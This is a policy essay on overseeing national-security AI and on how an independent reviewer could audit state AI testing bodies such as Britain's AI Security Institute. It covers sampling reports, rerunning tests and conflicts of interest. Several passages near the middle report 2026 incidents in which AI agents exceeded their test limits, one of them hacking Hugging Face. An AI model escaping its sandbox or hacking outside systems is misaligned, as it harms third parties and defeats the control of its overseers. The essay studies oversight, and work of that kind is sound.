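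An agency should negotiate safeguards before it signs a contract with a supplier, while it still has some bargaining power. The contract should let the reviewer test the product and learn where its data came from, and require the supplier to announce updates. If the supplier refuses these terms, the agency can buy from someone else or explain to the reviewer why it could not. The contract should also stop the supplier from keeping what the agency's searches reveal about its targets.

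Finally, the agency should log every change to the model, its data and its settings, with the date and the name of the person who approved it. It should keep old versions so that a reviewer can rerun a disputed decision on the system that made it. The log should also record when one model's results feed into another. If the first model wrongly marks someone as suspicious and the second learns from that result, correcting the first model will not remove the mistake from the second.

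### Why a 1% error rate can be a lot

Suppose a security agency uses a tool to screen a million people, 100 of whom are real targets. The tool flags all 100, but it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Innocent people | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,099 | 989,901 | 1,000,000 |

The tool flags about 10,000 innocent people, and only about one flagged person in 101 is a real target. An official could truthfully tell a minister that the tool is 99% accurate, and the minister might easily assume that 99% of the people it flags are dangerous.

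The tool can still help the agency narrow its search. Before the screening, one person in 10,000 was a target, compared with about one in 100 of those flagged. Whether the agency should use the tool depends on what happens to the people it flags. If an analyst spends 15 minutes checking each name against existing records, the work will take about 2,500 hours, and most of the people checked will never know about it. If officers detain everyone on the list, they will detain about 100 innocent people for each real target.

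The example also shows why human checks need testing. A bored analyst who dismisses every alert will be right 99% of the time but miss every target, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of the analyst's work.

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 50,000 of the million people screened belong to a minority for whom the false positive rate is 3%, while it is 0.9% for everyone else. The overall rate is still about 1%, but the tool wrongly flags about 1,500 members of the minority. The minority makes up 5% of the people screened but accounts for 15% of the false alarms.

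Raising the score needed for an alert would reduce false alarms. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the tool would flag about 1,000 innocent people, but it would probably miss some of the 100 targets. Choosing between those errors is a policy decision. A reviewer should find out who made it, because in many agencies an engineer may have made it by adjusting a setting.

### A new authority or wider existing offices

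In 2024 Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, proposed a dedicated reviewer for AI in Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. The federal government had just set rules for its own use of AI but exempted national security systems. Patel and Toomey wanted Congress to expand the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) or create a similar body, with a remit covering all AI in national security systems.

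The proposed authority would follow an AI system from the decision to use it through to its effects on people. A senior official in each agency would have to notify it of every existing or planned system. It would advise on privacy and discrimination before a system's launch, and could recommend that an agency stop using a system. It would have access to training data and test results, and could ask the Attorney General to subpoena the companies that built the systems. All its members would work full-time, unlike those of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and some would need expertise in machine learning.

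That last duty may be the most useful part of the proposal, because a reviewer cannot ask about a system it does not know exists. Deeks prefers to rely mainly on Congress, which could require the President to approve high-risk uses and report them, as already happens with covert action. Patel objects that such reports suit separate events, while an AI system may run continuously in the background. A permanent office that can review the same system repeatedly seems better suited to overseeing continuous use than a committee that waits to be notified.

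The proposal's weakness is that it is modeled on PCLOB, whose members turned out to have little protection from dismissal. Patel still argued in July 2025 for an independent board inside the executive branch, but that was before *Slaughter*.

Some might prefer to extend the remits of existing oversight offices rather than create a new AI reviewer. These offices already have security-cleared staff and secure rooms, and they know the agencies. AI is also rarely separate from an agency's other work. If GCHQ uses a model to sort intercepted messages, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office already inspects the interception, and a second reviewer would have to examine much of the same operation again. The two reviewers would also disagree about what counts as AI, which gets harder to define as companies add it to ordinary software.

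Widening an existing office works best if its remit is already broad. NSIRA could open its review without any new law, so Canada has little need for a new authority. IPCO's remit covers only investigatory powers, so it might have no say if an agency used AI to vet its own staff. Britain could extend that remit to cover all the intelligence agencies' uses of AI. Patel and Toomey pointed out that PCLOB's counterterrorism remit could exclude AI used against racial justice protesters or in counterintelligence programmes targeting Chinese Americans. The United States needs new legislation whether it widens PCLOB's remit or creates a new reviewer, and should probably use it to place the reviewer outside the executive branch.

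### Skills, scale and delay

Critics of either plan can reasonably doubt that a small office could understand the agencies' systems. Computer Weekly asked whether the six experts on IPCO's panel were capable of the job. At the end of 2023, PCLOB had 25 staff, of whom only one was identified as a technologist. Patel and Toomey would address this with higher pay and a committee of outside experts. A reviewer can also make the agency's engineers run tests that the reviewer has designed, which takes far less skill than building the system. But someone in the office must know enough to notice a badly run test, so one technologist is too few.

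The number of systems is a harder problem. The Justice Department's inventory grew by 31% in a year, and the FBI doubled its uses of AI. No reviewer could test them all. The office could concentrate on systems that affect someone's liberty, travel or privacy, and take a random sample of the rest in case the agency has described a dangerous system as harmless. AI might eventually help reviewers search logs and records. IPCO began exploring uses for it in late 2024, while insisting that people would still make its decisions. PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that the board had no such plans.

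Security officials may worry more about delay. According to Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, Deeks accepts that America and its allies will need to respond to some cyberattacks faster than humans can. Nobody could consult a reviewer during such an attack, but the offices that Patel and Toomey have in mind would examine the system's limits beforehand and its logs afterwards, rather than approve individual operations. Advice before launch could still delay an urgent project, so the law could let an agency go ahead in an emergency if it tells the reviewer at once and accepts a full review soon afterwards.

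So far the reviewers have been much slower than the agencies. PCLOB approved its study of the FBI's search tools in January 2017 and published it almost nine years later, partly because it kept losing members. The FBI had stopped using three of the commercial products the month before publication. A report on AI that takes even two years may describe a system that no longer exists. If reviewers wrote short reports on single systems and tested them again after each major update, ministers could still act on the findings.

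## What state AI evaluation bodies do and who checks them now

State AI evaluation bodies work much faster than PCLOB, often testing a new model before its public release, and they employ the technical staff that most independent reviewers lack. But they also belong to governments, depend on companies for access and keep many of their results secret, which are good reasons for someone to check them too.

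### Two testers and a regulator

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models it tests. No Act of Parliament created AISI or defines its job. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026).

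AISI has over 100 technical staff, and the government promised it an additional £120 million in October 2026 (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer that AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

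AISI publishes research on general trends. In May 2026, for example, it reported that the length of hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Ministers reveal much less about individual tests. Narayan's answer of October 2025 said that "over 30" models had been tested, and another answer the following April gave the same figure (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Either AISI had tested very few new models in those six months, or the figure had not been updated.

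The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes under the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, and also has no founding statute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of its voluntary testing agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without permission because anyone can download them. A state tester can publish criticism of a foreign rival's open model much more easily than of an unreleased model that a domestic company has shared in confidence.

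The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

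| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Powers in statute | None | None | AI Act |
| Access to models | Companies volunteer it | Companies volunteer it, at least formally | Companies must give it on demand |
| Power over a release | None | None of its own, but its parent department has used export controls | Can seek restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines |

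A company can challenge an EU fine at the Court of Justice, which gives the AI Office's findings an outside check that AISI's do not have. But this check only works against findings that are too harsh, because a company has no reason to challenge a lenient one.

### From an offer of access to a result

Suppose a company offers AISI a new model three weeks before its planned release. The company has already influenced the test results by deciding how long the testers will get and whether they will see the version it intends to sell or one with weaker safeguards, which better reveals what the model can do. It could also have decided not to offer the model at all.

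A company that refuses testing might not get bad publicity. After Google DeepMind let AISI test its Gemini 3 model before release, someone asked the government in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). This secrecy may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also protects those that refuse from public criticism.

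AISI then chooses the tests. Ministers influence the choice because they set its remit, and intelligence agencies because they know things the testers need. AISI works with the national security community, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, another of Narayan's written answers (2026). This is reasonable, since testers can hardly judge whether a model would help somebody build a weapon without advice from people who know which steps are difficult. However, those people also influence what counts as a worrying answer, and their agencies may have other interests. GCHQ, for example, might want to use a model that is good at hacking as well as warn the public about it.

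A test's design can also distort its result. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) did things their operators had not intended. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that in some of these cases the testers had set impossible tasks or misconfigured the test environment. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting on that assumption after they reached the real internet. A model might look more reckless in such a test than in ordinary use, or a tester might wrongly blame the setup for a real danger.

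A company whose model AISI tests usually has a chance to respond, because AISI works closely with developers to assess safeguards and suggest improvements. Showing the company the results is useful because it can correct mistakes, dispute the findings, or fix a fault and ask AISI to test again. But IPCO dropped a correct finding about MI5 after showing MI5 a draft, and a company with a release date to meet has at least as much reason as MI5 to dispute a finding.

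Officials and ministers then get the result and can ask the company to delay releasing the model, but the company may still release it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the company's safety assessment differs from the public body's.

Finally, someone decides what the public will see. The company can argue that details are commercially sensitive, and an intelligence agency can argue that they would help an attacker. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne did not name the evaluator, so it may not be a state body, but any evaluator that wants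 to see a company's next model will find it hard to refuse the company's redactions.

A minister can also choose to publish. On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They also thought current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon. Publishing it was the right decision, but an easy one, because the warning supported the policy he was announcing. A letter criticising the government's handling of AI would better test whether AISI can speak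 publicly when ministers would rather it didn't.

### Conflicts of interest

An auditor would probably start with AISI's dependence on companies' goodwill. If AISI writes a harsh report, the company can give it later or shorter access to its next model. No public evidence shows that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders could not tell if it had.

The government has other reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. The October package that included AISI's £120 million also set up a laboratory to use AI against biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits. The credits do not go to AISI, but the government now has more to lose if it falls out with two of the companies whose models AISI tests.

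Many leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) came from the organisations it deals with. A mid-2026 profile on its website lists an interim director who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer and a chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist and the research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI could hardly do its job without such people, just as Anderson needed a former GCHQ director to question GCHQ about its technology. An auditor should therefore check whether staff who hold shares in a company, or hope to work there, take part in testing its models. The auditor should also check how soon after leaving AISI staff can join a company whose secrets they have seen.

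Conflicts of interest have also caused a dispute at ARIA, a public body that funds cutting-edge research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain as chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having someone step out of particular decisions. A state AI evaluation body should answer that question before it hires anyone.

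Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's main adviser on AI at the same time, so she helped to run the body whose findings he might want advice about. She left both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). This arrangement gives AISI a voice at the centre of government, which is useful if its warnings are right, but it leaves nobody there well placed to doubt them.

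AISI's move to the Cabinet Office adds to the problem, because the Cabinet Office is now also responsible for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use more AI. If AISI reported a worrying result about a model that departments had just bought, it would embarrass the Cabinet Office.

### The change of name

Ministers can also change what AISI looks for. On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the official announcement, reposted as ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name would reflect the institute's focus on crime and on serious risks with security implications.

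Observers disagreed about what the renaming meant. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presented it as a definite shift towards cybersecurity and noted that Anthropic had formed a partnership with the government. Quinn, a technology journalist, compared it with the US policy change, in which President Trump had just revoked President Biden's order on AI risks. The OECD instead describes the renaming as broadening AISI's mandate by adding cyber threats to its original work on safety.

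AISI's letter of November 2026 at least partly supports the OECD's reading, because AISI was still working on loss of control of advanced AI, a classic safety concern. But a remit based on security leaves less room for harms such as discrimination, the first of the key risks discussed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The disagreement is hard to settle because no statute sets out AISI's remit. If one had, Kyle would have had to ask Parliament to change it, and anyone could have compared the old wording with the new.

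### When a test can stop a release

Test results matter more if governments use them to decide which models people can buy. That seems to have started in the United States in June 2026. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

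Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market will not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. But a proper licensing law would normally specify the standard companies had to meet, how long a decision would take and how to appeal.

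In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). An auditor would want to know whether any test result justified the action of 12 June, who had seen it, and what had changed by 1 July. The intervention may have worked well if Anthropic had added safeguards, but if nothing about the models had changed, either the original decision or its reversal needs explaining.

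Using results this way also puts pressure on the testers. Officials who want to punish a company for other reasons would find an alarming result useful, and those who want an American company to beat a Chinese one might prefer a mild result. Companies may respond by showing the testers as little as they can. A tester with no power over releases has less influence, but others have less reason to interfere with its work.

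### Who checks the testers

Parliamentary committees have done the most visible checking in Britain, but one had difficulty arranging a meeting with AISI. Byrne's committee asked for one in July 2026, and the request "went unconfirmed" for almost two months, according to a letter to AISI's director from the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called. AISI was changing departments at the time, which may explain some of the delay. It gave evidence on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four companies (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

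The committee's November report praised AISI's work and identified ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including no legal right of access to models and no independent verification of safety claims. None of the ten is specifically about checking AISI's own results. The committee formally scrutinises the business and science department, but AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office. Narayan is a minister in both, so the committee can still question him, though its claim to scrutinise AISI is weaker than if AISI were part of the department it oversees.

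Other committees have examined related subjects. Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights studied gaps in AI regulation. The Treasury Committee wrote about advanced models to the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends against hacking (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). MPs can ask good questions in these inquiries, but they can't rerun AISI's tests to check the results.

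Public auditors have wide access to documents and are good at finding waste, poor management and missing records. The National Audit Office can examine how the Cabinet Office spends AISI's money, and in the United States the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Commerce Department's inspector general can examine CAISI. The National Audit Office's 2024 report on AI covered how government departments were using it. An ordinary audit could establish whether AISI had kept to its budget and followed its own procedures, but probably not whether a test of a model's biological knowledge had measured anything useful.

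Freedom of information law is a limited check because its exemptions cover most of what someone would need to verify an evaluation result. AISI is part of a government department, so people can ask it for documents, but British law has exemptions for national security, commercial interests and anything that came from the intelligence agencies. American law has similar exemptions for classified and confidential business information.

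Outside scientists have the skills that the auditors and politicians lack. They can criticise AISI's published methods and repeat some of its tests on public models. AISI's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers. But scientists without clearance can't see the secret tests, and a company may have changed a model after AISI evaluated it and before releasing it. The advisory board's role is also to help the institute rather than audit it.

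AISI's incident in the summer of 2026 shows what happens without an outside checker. AISI had deliberately given the AI agents in the test access to the internet. When it detected the problem, it stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. Many agencies would have been less open. But Narayan also told Parliament that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all the summer's incidents, which is quite a serious criticism of a body that advises others on AI security. He said AISI was taking advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, but he didn't mention an outside investigator. By contrast, Anderson checked MI5's internal reviews after the terrorist attacks of 2017.

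In Britain, no independent body has the security clearance, skills and remit to check AISI's evaluation results. The National Cyber Security Centre has the clearance and skills, but it works with AISI and is part of an intelligence agency. IPCO has security-cleared technical advisers, but its remit covers surveillance and other investigatory powers. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material about the agencies but has no laboratory.

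In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) probably comes closest to an independent reviewer of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It can audit federal programmes and employs technologists and staff with security clearances, but checking CAISI's tests is not one of its regular tasks. Canada may have an easier route to independent review, because the broad remit of its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) might already cover the Canadian government's AI safety institute when it tests for dangerous abilities.

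### Bills and other proposals

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the US federal testing centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. House members introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the science committee advanced it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for the House Science Committee, would authorise $20 million a year. Testing would remain voluntary, and some of it would be classified. The director would decide whether to publish evaluations, but could not release material supplied by a company without its consent. That material would also be exempt from freedom of information requests. The centre's founding law would give it a conflict of interest by requiring it both to support American leadership in AI and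 to measure AI's risks.

No government could use information a company had supplied to regulate the activity that information covered. That might make companies more candid, but it might also have made it harder for the Commerce Department to rely on such information in an action like the one against Anthropic.

H.R. 9363 provides for no independent reviewer. The Commerce Secretary would report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals and measures of success, and NIST's internal procedures would apply to its publications. The law would expire after five years. Britain's emergency surveillance law of 2014 also had an expiry date, but it required a review by Anderson. H.R. 9363 requires no such review, so Congress would have to decide whether to renew the centre largely on the government's account of its work.

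The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, mainly regulates AI companies. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess them continuously, and all developers of the most advanced models would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, and the company would get a rapid hearing.

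The GAO would report every year on whether the private auditors were still independent of the industry. This is a sensible safeguard that Congress could easily extend to the government's own evaluators. As introduced, the bill instead relies on a new under secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without a fixed term or Senate confirmation. The hearing would protect companies from an excessive suspension but, like the EU's court, would do nothing about a danger that officials had missed or ignored.

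Britain has had less to debate. A public petition in 2025 asked for AISI to become a statutory body with power to test models before release and block dangerous ones, which its supporters thought would also protect AISI's impartiality. The petition did not ask for an independent reviewer. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) showed 15 signatures at an early stage and predicted 84 by the November deadline, far below the 10,000 needed for a government response. When the government was asked in the House of Lords about giving AISI binding regulatory functions, the minister emphasised its commitment to scientific research (Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

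Ministers have since become more open to legislation. In an October 2026 speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The bill he has promoted most, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to manage cyber threats, including those involving AI. By his account, it deals with those services' defences, not with AISI's legal status. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new AI oversight body with real powers over the whole supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). Such a body could examine AISI's work or simply rely on it, depending on how Parliament wrote its remit.

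Burnham's plan of 30 November makes independent verification one of four principles for an international agreement. He wants independent experts to check whether developers are managing risks properly, and suggested they might work inside the companies' laboratories. They would see much more there than in a three-week test, but they could grow sympathetic to the people they worked with. The principle applies to developers, and Burnham proposed no similar check on the government's own testers.

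## How a reviewer could audit a state AI evaluation body

No country seems to have an independent reviewer who audits the results of a state AI evaluation body. None of the main AI bills before the British Parliament or the US Congress in November 2026 appears to propose one. Lawmakers have concentrated on checking AI companies.

The closest provision is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would have the Government Accountability Office check private auditors' independence every year, and would let a Commerce Department official order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a private auditor's findings. It gives nobody a similar power over the department's own testers.

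Other American proposals deal with accidents or with private evaluators. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's plan for a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rely on tests by AI companies or by vendors they choose. An accident board might one day investigate a state evaluation body, since Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported one of last summer's incidents itself, but it would act only after something had gone wrong.

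The most useful research is by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that an independent evaluator needs the capacity to run and repeat tests over time, as well as the freedom to choose its methods and publish its findings. They studied the three joint tests that the international network of AI safety institutes has published, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no published record shows it running a model. A reviewer who asked AISI good questions but left it to run every test would be in much the same position as Kenya's institute.

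Nobody has yet tried the audit described below. It is designed by analogy with the reviews of security powers and with the rules the FRONTIER Act would set for private auditors. Details without a named source are suggestions.

### Three possible designs

The cheapest option is to widen the remit of an existing security reviewer. In Britain the obvious candidate is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which has security-cleared staff, secure rooms and a panel of technical advisers. It already inspects GCHQ, so it could follow an AISI test result to an intelligence agency and see what the agency did with it. But IPCO's legal right to information covers investigatory powers, so Parliament would have to extend that right to AISI's files. Its advisers may also know much more about surveillance than about testing AI models, and the new work would compete with its existing inspections.

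A separate AI reviewer could hire staff only for this job. It would start slowly, because new staff might wait six months for clearance. It would also have to recruit from a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for AISI or the companies. This option would cost the most. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had 25 staff and a budget of $12.3 million in 2023, according to Just Security. An AI reviewer of that size would cost more than half of the $20 million a year that H.R. 9363 would authorise for America's testing centre. About ten people, half of them technical, seems more realistic for an office that checks a sample of tests.

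The third possibility is a parliamentary auditor, such as the GAO or Britain's National Audit Office. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that the GAO and departments' inspectors general could audit agencies that use AI. It also considers audit units inside the agencies, but warns that these may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they examine. A parliamentary auditor avoids that problem because ministers do not employ it. But it may not get access to intelligence, and it has little experience of judging model tests.

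| Design | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen an existing security reviewer | Already cleared for secrets; needs a new right to the institute's files | Some technical advice, little experience of model tests | Established, but used to working closely with agencies | Lowest |
| New AI reviewer with technical staff | As good as its statute; slow start because of vetting | Best | Depends on who appoints it; few experts without ties | Highest |
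| Parliamentary auditor | Good for ordinary records, uncertain for intelligence | Strong on audit, weaker on models | Best | Moderate |

Britain should probably create a separate reviewer but house it in IPCO's secure premises, which would save money and some of the delay. The Cabinet Office should not choose the reviewer, because AISI belongs to it. In the United States, the GAO looks like the better choice, since the President cannot dismiss its head as he dismissed PCLOB's members. Canada could begin with the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), if its remit does cover the Canadian institute, and add technical staff. But NSIRA's budget is shrinking, so the government would have to pay for the added staff.

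### Fixing the question and finding every test

A reviewer can ask whether AISI tested competently and whether ministers and the public got a fair account of the results, but shouldn't try to decide whether a model is safe. According to an early account by the trade association techUK (2024), AISI itself aimed to give early warning of possible harm, not to certify models as safe or unsafe. Before seeing any results, the reviewer should publish these two questions and a definition of which changes to a report would count as serious.

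A reviewer could also usefully check a statement that Narayan, the AI minister, made to Parliament in March 2026. He said that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. This may be accurate, but Parliament has had no way to check it. AISI's records should show when it reported each vulnerability, what the company did and whether AISI then tested the fix.

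The reviewer then needs a register of every evaluation AISI has begun, including any it abandoned or never published. As techUK described the original plan, AISI would publish selected results and keep its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Both precautions are sensible, but they mean that outsiders see only what AISI selects. For each test, the register should give the exact model version, the dates, who chose the test, any limits the company set, the result, who received it, and why AISI published or withheld it. It should also list the models that companies refused to provide.

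An institute could hide a test by leaving it off the register. To catch this, the reviewer can compile a second list of tests from records kept for other purposes, such as bills for computing time, login details supplied by companies and staff calendars. If AISI paid for a week of computing on a model that is not in the register, its staff should be able to explain why.

### How many reports to check

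The reviewer should personally draw a random sample from the register. If AISI picked the cases, the audit would have the same weakness as the Bulk Powers Review, in which the agencies chose their own examples.

Suppose an institute has 200 evaluation reports, and somebody has materially altered 10% of them, perhaps by removing a worrying result after a company complained. The chance that a randomly chosen report is unaltered is 0.9. The chance that 22 randomly chosen reports are all unaltered is about 0.9^22, or just under 10%. The chance of finding at least one altered report is therefore:

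1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90%

The real figure is slightly higher, about 91%, because the reviewer will not draw the same report twice. A sample of 29 reports would raise it to at least 95%. Even a small office could therefore find a widespread problem without reading every report.

However, the calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every alteration in the sample. If the reviewer misses half of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 22 falls to about 68%. The sample is also likely to miss a rare problem. If an official altered only one of the 200 reports, which might be the one on the most dangerous model of the year, the reviewer would have an 11% chance of drawing it.

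The reviewer should therefore add some cases deliberately: tests of the most capable models, reports that appeared unusually late and any result that came shortly before a government decision. These cases must stay out of the percentages, because they will contain more problems than a random sample would. A clean random sample also does not prove that every report is sound. Even if all 22 sampled reports are unaltered, the share of altered reports across the register could be nearly 13%, at the 95% confidence level.

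### Comparing results, drafts and the final text

For each report in the sample, the reviewer should compare the raw results with every draft, the comments on each draft and the final text. Many changes will have legitimate reasons. A company may have shown that AISI misread a log, or an intelligence agency may have asked AISI to remove the description of a step in making a weapon. The reviewer should look for changes that would alter a reader's view of the model, and for the evidence behind them.

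In the Agent X case, IPCO mistakenly accepted assurances in place of documents. This suggests that if AISI removed a finding after a company objected, its file should contain evidence that the finding was wrong, not just a firm assurance from the company's safety team.

Two people should judge each change independently, ideally without knowing which company made the model, and then compare their answers. They should look for exaggeration as well as softening, since an institute that wants a bigger budget has a reason to make models sound more dangerous. The reviewer also needs to check how the result is reported outside AISI, because an accurate 40-page report can be reduced to a misleading paragraph in a minister's briefing.

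### Rerunning tests and reading a string of failures

The reviewer has to rerun some tests to check whether the original result was right, because even a careful comparison of documents cannot show this. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, data, money or model access behind it were never more than partially independent. A reviewer who borrows AISI's computers and staff has a similar problem, so the reviewer's own technical staff should do at least some of the reruns on separate machines.

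Downloadable models are the easiest to retest. If AISI tested a model through its developer's servers, the reviewer will need the developer's help, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn that version. AISI's agreements should therefore require companies to keep each tested version available for a fixed period.

AI models can give different answers to the same question, so the reviewer has to compare success rates. If AISI recorded 30 successes in 100 attempts and the reviewer gets 24, chance could easily explain the difference. If the reviewer gets 10, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the two teams should look for a difference in how they set up the test.

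The reviewer should be especially careful with results of zero. Suppose one of the 22 sampled reports describes a model that failed all 60 attempts at a hacking task, and an official told ministers that the model "cannot" do it. A model with a true success rate of 5% would still fail all 60 attempts in about one in 20 such tests (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), so the test can't rule out a success rate of about 5% at 95% confidence.

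Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three: after *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. It comes from finding the rate *p* at which *n* straight failures would have a 5% probability:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column of the table shows why a small rate matters when someone can keep trying.

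| Failures, with no successes | True success rate could be as high as | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

An accurate briefing would have told ministers that the model failed all 60 attempts, and that its success rate under those conditions was probably below 5%. Whether that is low enough depends on the task, since a 5% success rate would be alarming for shutting down a power station but only a nuisance for guessing one employee's password.

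### When the test itself is bad

Neither calculation can detect a badly designed test. The sample of 22 can reveal reports that do not match the results, but an accurate report of such a test would still match. The upper limit from the rule of three applies only under the conditions of the test. If the testers forgot to install a program that the model needed, the model could fail all 300 attempts, giving an apparent upper limit of 1%, even though it might succeed half the time with the program installed.

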